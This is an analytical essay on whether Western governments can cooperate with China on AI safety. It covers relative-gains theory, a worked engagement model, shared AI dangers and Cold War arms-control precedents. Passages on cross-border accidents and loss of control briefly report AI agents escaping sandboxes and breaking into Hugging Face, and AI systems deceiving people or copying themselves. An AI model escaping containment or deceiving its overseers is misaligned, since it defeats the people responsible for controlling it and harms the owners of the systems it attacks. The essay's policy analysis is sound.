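Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less when there are more competitors. Suppose country A makes a deal in which it gains 2 and country B gains 3. If B is A's only rival, A has fallen behind by 1. If A has ten rivals, it has fallen 1 behind B but moved 2 ahead of the other nine. Refusing the deal also becomes risky, because B can make it with another country. Snidal also found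 that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

Grieco continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), objecting that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it.

For AI, the answer probably differs by country. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, in which Snidal agrees that relative gains are a real obstacle. American officials who worry about helping a rival therefore have a serious argument, at least where cooperation would speed up Chinese development. The argument is weaker for measures that prevent a disaster likely to hurt both countries about equally. Most of WAICO's signatories are not competing with China for the lead in AI. Togo has little reason to mind if China gains more from a training programme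 than Togo does, although it might reasonably worry about depending on Chinese suppliers.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations fit together. All the numbers here are invented, and none is an estimate of anything.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to engage with a Chinese proposal that includes a safety commitment. China complies with probability *p*, and if it does, the government gets a safety benefit, *S*, worth 10. Engaging takes staff and money, and the government may have to reveal information, for a total direct loss, *c*, of 1. The government also loses influence, *D*, worth 3, because its presence makes China's norms more acceptable and helps China set the agenda. But it may also lose influence, *D*₀, by staying away, since others will then write the rules without it.

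Engaging is worth *pS* − *c* − *D* on average, and staying away is worth −*D*₀. So engagement pays if

*pS* > *c* + *D* − *D*₀

If the government loses no influence by staying away, *D*₀ is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 + 3 = 4, so the government should engage if the chance of compliance is above 0.4. If it loses 2 by staying away, the right-hand side falls to 2 and the break-even chance to 0.2. China is no more trustworthy in the second case, but the government needs less confidence in it because part of the influence would be lost anyway. Critics of engagement who count *D* but ignore *D*₀ therefore set the break-even chance too high, and supporters who ignore *D* set it too low.

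China's motive affects the formula only through *p* and *D*. The safety benefit is the same whether China complies out of fear, vanity or calculation. The direct cost doesn't depend on China's reasons either, and in the model, *D*₀ depends only on what other countries do. But a China that wants only prestige may be less likely to keep commitments that nobody can check, which lowers *p*. It may also try harder to present every foreign delegation as an endorsement, which raises *D*.

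The table gives three invented cases, with *D*₀ at 2 throughout.

| China's main motive | Monitoring | *p* | *D* | *pS* | *c* + *D* − *D*₀ | Does engagement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of dangerous AI | Weak | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Prestige | Strong | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Prestige | Weak | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | No |

China has the same motive in the last two cases, but engagement is worthwhile in only one. Anyone who rejects engagement because of China's motives has to argue that those motives make *p* low enough, or *D* high enough, that engagement isn't worthwhile.

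The model leaves out several things, and some of them could reverse the result. Perhaps the most important is that China might test its models without any agreement. If the probability of that is *q*, engagement adds only (*p* − *q*)*S*. For the frightened government in the table's first row, a *q* of 0.5 would reduce the safety benefit of engagement from 6 to 1, which is less than its net cost of 2. So a sincere concern for safety can make an agreement less valuable. The agreement adds most if China is in a stag hunt, willing to test its models but only if others do the same.

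The formula also assumes that a government loses nothing further if China cheats. This is roughly true if the government only attends a conference, but not if it delays its own models in return for a Chinese promise. If the government would lose an extra 5 when China cheats, the break-even chance with *D*₀ at 2 rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. A realist would also subtract whatever China gains relative to its partner.

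*D*₀ also depends partly on China's motive. A government that badly wants influence will take full advantage of a rival's presence, but it may do the same with the rival's absence. If the rival's losses from taking part and from staying away grow by the same amount, its decision doesn't change.

Real governments can also decide in stages. They can attend a few meetings, see whether China does what it promised, revise their estimate of *p* and stop if it is too low. This makes a small first step more attractive than the formula suggests, provided that they can stop without losing much.

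The formula also adds together different people's gains and losses. Everyone might benefit from a safer AI system, but the loss *D* could fall largely on Chinese dissidents, or on internet users in a country that adopts Chinese rules. A foreign ministry could correctly conclude that engagement benefits its own citizens overall and still owe those people an explanation of why they should bear the loss.

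## Which AI dangers do China and Western governments both want to prevent?

Beijing's motives matter less for those AI disasters that would hurt China as much as anyone else. Two governments share a real interest in preventing a disaster if it would harm both of them no matter who caused it, and if neither would lose a weapon or an advantage by preventing it. If their officials only use the same words, the agreement may disappear as soon as they have to define those words.

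China and Western governments have the most in common on preventing engineered pandemics and keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They have less in common on cyberattacks. Beijing and Washington both refuse to slow AI development.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists, not governments, have produced the most detailed common list of dangers. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and influenced several arms control treaties.

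The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park in England on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The four founders and others called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, Bengio, Russell, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed a more specific list of "red lines" for AI. One red line, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

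In Venice in September 2024, signatories including Hinton and Yao described AI safety as a "global public good". The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. TMTPost reports that Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the statement.

The London dialogue of 17–19 April 2026 was mostly about criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders as signatories. The signatories asked governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

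None of these scientists can commit a government, but Yao has some official standing. He helps lead China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI.

### Engineered pandemics

A contagious pathogen can spread across borders, so an attack in Europe could kill people in Shanghai within weeks. The same risk makes it a poor weapon for a government with a large population of its own to protect.

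Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London declaration in English and Chinese. The signatories judged that within two years, the best AI models went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments failed. By mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The trend is worrying, though this evidence doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon.

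Officially, China and Western governments are close on which AI dangers they want to prevent. In July 2026, Xi called for measures against the "malicious use" of AI. A year earlier, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank had warned a Shanghai audience about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China, Britain and the European Union also backed the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and more than 100 other experts warned that AI had increased the threat of new biological weapons. The United States declined to back it, according to the blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

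The most useful joint measure may be screening DNA orders, which would not require either side to show the other anything about its AI models. Laboratories and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. The London signatories want governments to make this screening mandatory and to coordinate it internationally. Coordination matters because a terrorist turned away by a Chinese company can try a European one, and vice versa.

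Governments could also warn each other when a model gives real help with a pathogen. The warning could name the model and describe how serious the problem is without explaining how the testers got the answer. China and Western governments have a real shared interest in preventing such help, and a selfish government has about as much reason to act on it as a generous one.

### Cyberattacks

Both sides depend on hospitals, power grids and banks that run on vulnerable software. The London signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would be able to carry out some attacks that once required a state. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in the same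 month, American researchers used AI to find a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million users in China.

But governments carry out cyberattacks too. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes the safety of the most advanced models as a natural shared interest, comparable to the American and Soviet interest in avoiding accidental nuclear war, but notes that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value and that neither country is likely to give up its ability to hack. In late 2025, a group allegedly working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, in cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

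The London signatories proposed that leading AI countries share signs of attacks in progress and tell each other about software flaws. The first is easier than the second. A government loses little by passing on the address of a server that a ransomware gang uses. If it knows of a flaw in widely used software, however, it may prefer to keep quiet and exploit it. There is some precedent for cooperation against criminals, since China and the United States have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

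China and Western governments both want to stop private hackers. But an agreement on "cyberattacks" in general would probably not reflect a shared goal, because each side counts the other among the attackers.

### What counts as misuse?

Chen's article also suggests that Chinese and Western officials may mean different things when they talk about AI dangers. His list starts with "hostile forces" using AI to wage "public-opinion wars", for instance by fabricating political rumours and inciting social divisions. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he wrote of threats to China's political and ideological security. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, not that AI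 agents will kill everyone.

Like China, Western governments worry about deepfakes and foreign propaganda. But Chinese officials may also consider it misuse when an AI-written article criticises the Communist Party, which Western officials regard as ordinary political speech. If both sides sign a promise to prevent "misuse" without defining the word, Beijing can cite the promise when it censors its critics.

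The obvious solution is to name the harm, as the London signatories did by limiting their declaration to cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Even so, the declaration's English text and official Chinese translation differ. In the English, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI. In the Chinese, they are people acting without a government's authorisation, for ideological, financial or other motives. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The stated stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These are probably translation errors, and nobody's obligations depend on them, but such differences would matter in a treaty.

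### Open models

The two sides also differ over whether to limit misuse by keeping models closed. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. The International AI Safety Report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. A company can block a customer who asks its closed model for help with a virus, but it can't block someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, or recall that model after releasing it.

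The London signatories therefore particularly emphasize testing open models before release. They also want developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, so that users who remove a model's safeguards can get less of it from the model. They expect filtering to slow the spread of these capabilities but not stop it.

Beijing would lose more from such restrictions than Washington would, because open models bring China so many foreign users. Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that Xi's July speech showed he was not ready to abandon open source despite the safety concerns. She does expect more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

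Werbach found in 2025 that the Chinese and American governments were both coming to support open models. These models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because the more restricted American models had proved less useful. Both governments want to stop terrorists from using AI, but they have not agreed on how much openness to give up to do so.

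### Loss of control

The Communist Party tolerates few rivals for power, and Chinese officials have described how an AI system might become one. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this warning to a safety framework of September 2024, in which officials wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added a sudden leap in intelligence to these risks. In the third version, from September 2026, they noted that AI was increasingly able to deceive people, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

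The Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 16 November 2026, warning that AI could go through an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

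China has also imposed some burdens on its companies. Under rules that three agencies issued in May 2026, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and users must keep the final say over decisions. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, thinks it would be the first in the world.

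Washington's position is less consistent. In September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", and two months later he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A European government that doubts Beijing's sincerity about loss of control has some reason to doubt Washington's too.

Chatham House's reading of "human control" as control by Party bodies is a more serious objection. A surveillance system that does exactly what the Chinese police tell it to would be under human control in Beijing's sense, but it is also what many Western critics of China fear. Rebecca Arcesati told DigiChina it was still unclear whether China's leaders worried about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it, meaning whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. A July essay in the Party's theory journal gave human control a broader meaning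 that included preserving human judgement and power.

Yet to keep AI under its control, the Party needs reliable ways to detect when an AI agent isn't following instructions and shut it down, as does every Western government. China and Western governments disagree about who should have that power and for what purpose. A joint text that requires developers to show that they can stop a system therefore rests on a shared interest. If the text only endorses "human control", each side can take the phrase to mean control by its own political system.

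Shared tests would be a sensible place to start. Each country could check whether its models try to copy themselves, deceive their testers or break out of a sandbox, a sealed computing environment used for experiments. Loss of control is an established subject of international research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing that risk.

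Common limits are harder to agree on, because companies are already working towards one of the red lines that the scientists drew in Beijing. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. They include Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to the call's *Individual Signatories* page. Zhipu meanwhile wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. People could still approve each step, so this wouldn't necessarily cross the line, but they would have less to do. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving AI.

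### Slowing down

One precaution against AI systems escaping human control is to build them more slowly. Beijing has rejected this. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for a more measured pace. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described their appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

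The suspicion had some basis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the United States and its partners should try "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that they could go more slowly. Any Chinese government, however frightened of AI, would probably have refused a slowdown on those terms. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about how seriously Beijing takes the danger.

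Chinese developers have other reasons to keep going. Some engineers at China's top laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because their models were still months or more behind the American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour simply because their models are more advanced. If so, Chinese fears should grow as Chinese models improve. But China doesn't want to slow down while it is behind, and Amodei's plan depends on democracies staying ahead, so the two conditions can't be met at the same time.

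American politicians are no keener. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing through AI rules would make the United States lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

A narrower kind of delay may be possible. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for them. The London signatories want governments and developers to agree in advance on levels of cyber capability at which a company would have to test a model and, if necessary, postpone its release. A competitive government would accept this more easily than a general slowdown, because it would delay only models with a specific problem, and only until the developer fixed it.

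### Nuclear command

The clearest agreement between leaders is about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding about military decisions in November 2026.

China and Western governments both want to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Neither side would gain from such a war, so each has good reason to keep a promise to prevent it even if the other can't inspect its command system, which makes an agreement on this close to self-enforcing.

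The formula would still allow a general to make the final decision with only five minutes to act on an AI system's report that missiles are coming, and no other source of information. Rivals could help each other with this kind of problem without revealing much. In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both countries benefited and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. A modern equivalent might be sharing a method for checking whether an AI system tends to raise false alarms.

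There is much less agreement on military uses of AI outside nuclear command, where the shared interest in keeping humans involved is so far mostly verbal. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless there are clear limits.

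### Accidents that cross borders

AI accidents have begun to reach other people's computers. In July there was a break-in at Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

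Both sides have a commercial reason to prevent AI accidents, even those that happen elsewhere. The London signatories recalled that the Chernobyl disaster devastated the nuclear industry worldwide, including in countries with much safer reactors. Chinese and American companies could both lose customers after a serious AI accident, regardless of whose model caused it.

Governments would need to agree on some details before they could report AI accidents to each other. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident, what information to share, who should receive it, and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that companies keep private.

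Before an AI accident, neither government knows whether its own company will cause it or its own country will be harmed, so both can gain from a rule that requires prompt reports. That shared interest weakens after an accident, when the government whose company caused it would often rather keep quiet and the victim wants to know everything. A promise to discuss incidents as they arise would therefore be worth much less than detailed rules agreed in advance.

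### Safety research that rivals can share

Common tests and secure models both require technical work, which can leak. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on AI safety: it may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The table applies these risks to the four kinds of research they examined, combining the two risks about capabilities.

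| Research area | Could it make AI more capable? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could a rival abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Yes, if inspectors learn about chips or security | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Common protocols and standards | Very unlikely | Not if they cover what both sides already know | Not directly, but it may push for rules that favour its companies |
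| Shared software and computing power | Yes, since both have many uses | Sometimes | Yes, by misusing or tampering with them |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes, through methods that draw out a model's best performance | Yes, especially for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, if it gets privileged access to models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and tests, although they don't advise against the other two.

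Verification is relatively safe because it checks an existing claim. For example, an inspector could confirm that China stayed within a declared limit on the computing power used to train a model without learning how the model works. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other photograph their territory from unarmed aircraft, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could work under similar restrictions. To prevent hidden flaws in the verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying people who find weaknesses.

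The same researchers suggest common standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. Governments could develop encryption methods together, as countries already agree on cryptographic standards, and keep their own defences secret. This would help keep closed models away from terrorists, but it would not help with models whose developers publish the weights.

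Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier to share because testers must find out the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. Sharing a weapons test that used a similar trick would show a rival how to get more out of its own models. So the research that would help most against biological and cyber misuse is not the safest for rivals to share.

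They can get around part of this problem by working in parallel. The London signatories recommend that each leading AI country build its own capacity to test for cyber and biological dangers. China and the United States could then agree on which abilities to test for and compare their conclusions while keeping their methods private. But each would have to take the other's word for the results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua University researcher Dong Ting wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that expose neither model weights nor trade secrets. She admits that politics would still affect where they drew the red lines and whose test data they used.

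Scientific cooperation can build on existing ties. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the United States' most frequent foreign partner.

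## Have rivals with selfish motives kept useful agreements before?

Rivals have made agreements for openly selfish reasons before and kept some of them, but a shared interest in preventing a disaster doesn't guarantee that governments will keep their promises. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox and later destroyed thousands of missiles under each other's inspection. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it for at least seventeen years. In 2015 China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions into foreign networks fell by about 90% between 2014 and 2016, although the promise may have had little to do with the drop.

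### Smallpox

In 1958, soon after returning to the World Health Organization (WHO), the Soviet Union proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. Moscow offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* explains that it had selfish reasons. The country had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Soviet leaders also wanted to show off their success and challenge American influence at the WHO.

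The United States gave the plan almost no support. It saw smallpox eradication as a Soviet initiative and was already paying for a WHO campaign against malaria. For several years the smallpox programme had a handful of staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while the disease killed about two million people annually. Some WHO officials also doubted that eradication was possible, so rivalry doesn't explain the whole delay.

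President Lyndon Johnson changed American policy in 1965 to support smallpox eradication, and his reasons were as self-interested as Moscow's. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* traces the decision to the failing malaria campaign and to the damage the Vietnam War was doing to America's reputation in poor countries. One official told a domestic audience that he spoke "only of hard-headed self-interest", arguing that disease and poverty bred communism. Eradication would also save money. The United States spent $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home and eventually contributed about $32 million to eradicating it abroad. Success would therefore repay the contribution in about two years.

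The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine, and the United States provided much of the money. Each could easily see whether the other's help had arrived, and laboratories could test the vaccine. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, settled the problem privately with Soviet officials. The private approach worked because nobody was trying to cheat. A public complaint would have embarrassed Moscow, and the campaign might have lost its main supplier.

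The campaign recorded its last case in 1977. Manela thinks the WHO helped by taking credit that neither superpower would have given the other. A government that wants safety from AI but doesn't want to raise China's prestige might want a similar arrangement, but this would be harder to achieve in WAICO, which China proposed and hosts, than in an established UN body.

### Nuclear missiles and a Siberian radar

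The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's nuclear missiles. One aim was to make both sides less likely to start a war, since neither could block the other's retaliation. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often use arms control talks to gain an advantage over a rival, and that President Richard Nixon's administration pursued both aims in this treaty.

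The Soviet Union broke the treaty. In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar faced inland, although the treaty required it to face outward, and it could have helped direct a nationwide missile defence. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged in a private note of December 1986, available from George Washington University, that it contradicted the treaty.

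The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that Washington demanded that Moscow dismantle the radar before the two countries concluded a treaty on strategic weapons. The Soviet Union stopped building it in October 1988 and publicly admitted the violation a year later. By May 1990 it had begun dismantling the radar, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

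Satellites did not prevent this violation, and reversing it took nearly seven years. But large radars take years to build, and the Americans found this one about four years before they expected it to be operational. As in Fearon's model, the speed of detection mattered only relative to how quickly the violator could benefit.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. NATO responded by stationing American missiles in Europe from 1983, which Moscow had tried hard to prevent. Each side therefore stood to gain from the other's compliance.

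The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) describes how inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and visited declared sites at short notice. Each country could also continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's factories. In the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an official of the American inspectors' agency recalled that they had to visit 133 Soviet facilities in the first two months.

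By the deadline in June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Federation of American Scientists puts the Soviet share at 1,846, more than twice the American one. Moscow accepted a deal that looked unequal, probably because it removed nearby missiles that threatened the Soviet Union.

The INF Treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, after thirteen years. In July 2014, the United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Russia denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 without progress and again in 2017. The United States withdrew in 2019. Nobody can know whether continued inspections would have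 prevented the breakdown.

Even an agreement with inspections depends on the wider relationship between its parties. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a later nuclear treaty.

Inspections on the INF scale are unusual. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off prevents most agreements, because a deal needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to defeat. Most Cold War agreements therefore covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself, for instance by satellite.

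### Biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty with on-site inspections and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons but gave them no way to check on one another.

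The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it the largest such programme any country has ever undertaken.

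It is still unclear why Moscow did this. It may have feared that the United States was cheating, and the United States had given it some reason to. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. They stopped in 1971. This was a bad way to prepare for a treaty that nobody could verify, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

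In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik became the first major defector from the programme to the West. The University of Maryland (2019) describes him as director of one of the programme's four major research institutes. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to shut the programme down as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed.

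Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to abolish it. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators let the talks drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

By contrast, American and European governments gained access to many of the programme's civilian facilities by paying to convert them to peaceful work. Russia opened the places where it received something in return.

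### Hacking for trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. Washington wanted to protect American companies, and Beijing had an immediate reason to agree because American officials were reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals just before Xi's state visit.

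The best measurements come from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 hit organisations in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

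In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the decline in espionage had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Espionage dropped further before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye gave three main explanations for the decline:

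- **Military reform.** Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for their own purposes.
- **Public exposure.** In February 2013 FireEye's researchers had traced years of corporate theft to a particular Chinese military unit, which made it easier for Washington to confront Beijing.
- **American punishment.** The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers.

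FireEye concluded that the agreement was only "one point amongst dramatic changes". The threat of sanctions probably helped to produce the agreement, so the two are hard to separate. But the threat can't explain why intrusions were already falling in 2014, whereas the indictments and the military reforms might.

FireEye's figures are also limited because the company could see only part of the world's networks, and some hackers may have become better at hiding. It also could not always tell commercial theft from military spying, since some software, such as navigation software, is useful to both airlines and air forces. Still, the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. It later cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast, partly because its customers' incidents had become smaller and shorter, according to the International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking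 causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

The hacking later returned. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with stealing data from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so Beijing had less goodwill to lose. FireEye's 2016 figures end too early to show when the hacking increased again or by how much.

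### Why some agreements worked better

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Could the other side see cheating? | What did a party gain by complying? | What did exposure cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes, from deliveries and vaccine tests | Fewer imported cases, lower costs and prestige | Little, since officials handled problems quietly | Eradication |
| Nuclear arms limits | Usually, by satellite or inspection | Fewer threatening weapons on the other side | Delay to a treaty Moscow wanted, in the radar case | Long compliance with some serious violations |
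| Biological weapons | Barely, until a scientist defected | Little, if the other side had already disarmed | Diplomatic pressure | Massive Soviet violation |
| Commercial hacking | Partly, through private investigators | Relief from threatened sanctions | Indictments and possible sanctions | A large fall, then a return |

The most useful comparison is between two 1972 treaties, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Leonid Brezhnev's government signed both, and the Soviet Union violated both. The ABM violation was a radar that satellites could photograph, while the biological weapons work took place inside laboratories, where satellites could not see it. The Soviet Union eventually took down the radar, but the biological programme continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet motives in general can't explain this difference, although Moscow may have valued biological weapons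 more than the radar.

Visibility alone was not enough. Washington made the radar an obstacle to a strategic arms treaty, but it signed the treaty in July 1991 despite Gorbachev's denials about biological weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, its rivals can expect few consequences for cheating. The radar is a partial counterexample, since Washington insisted on its removal.

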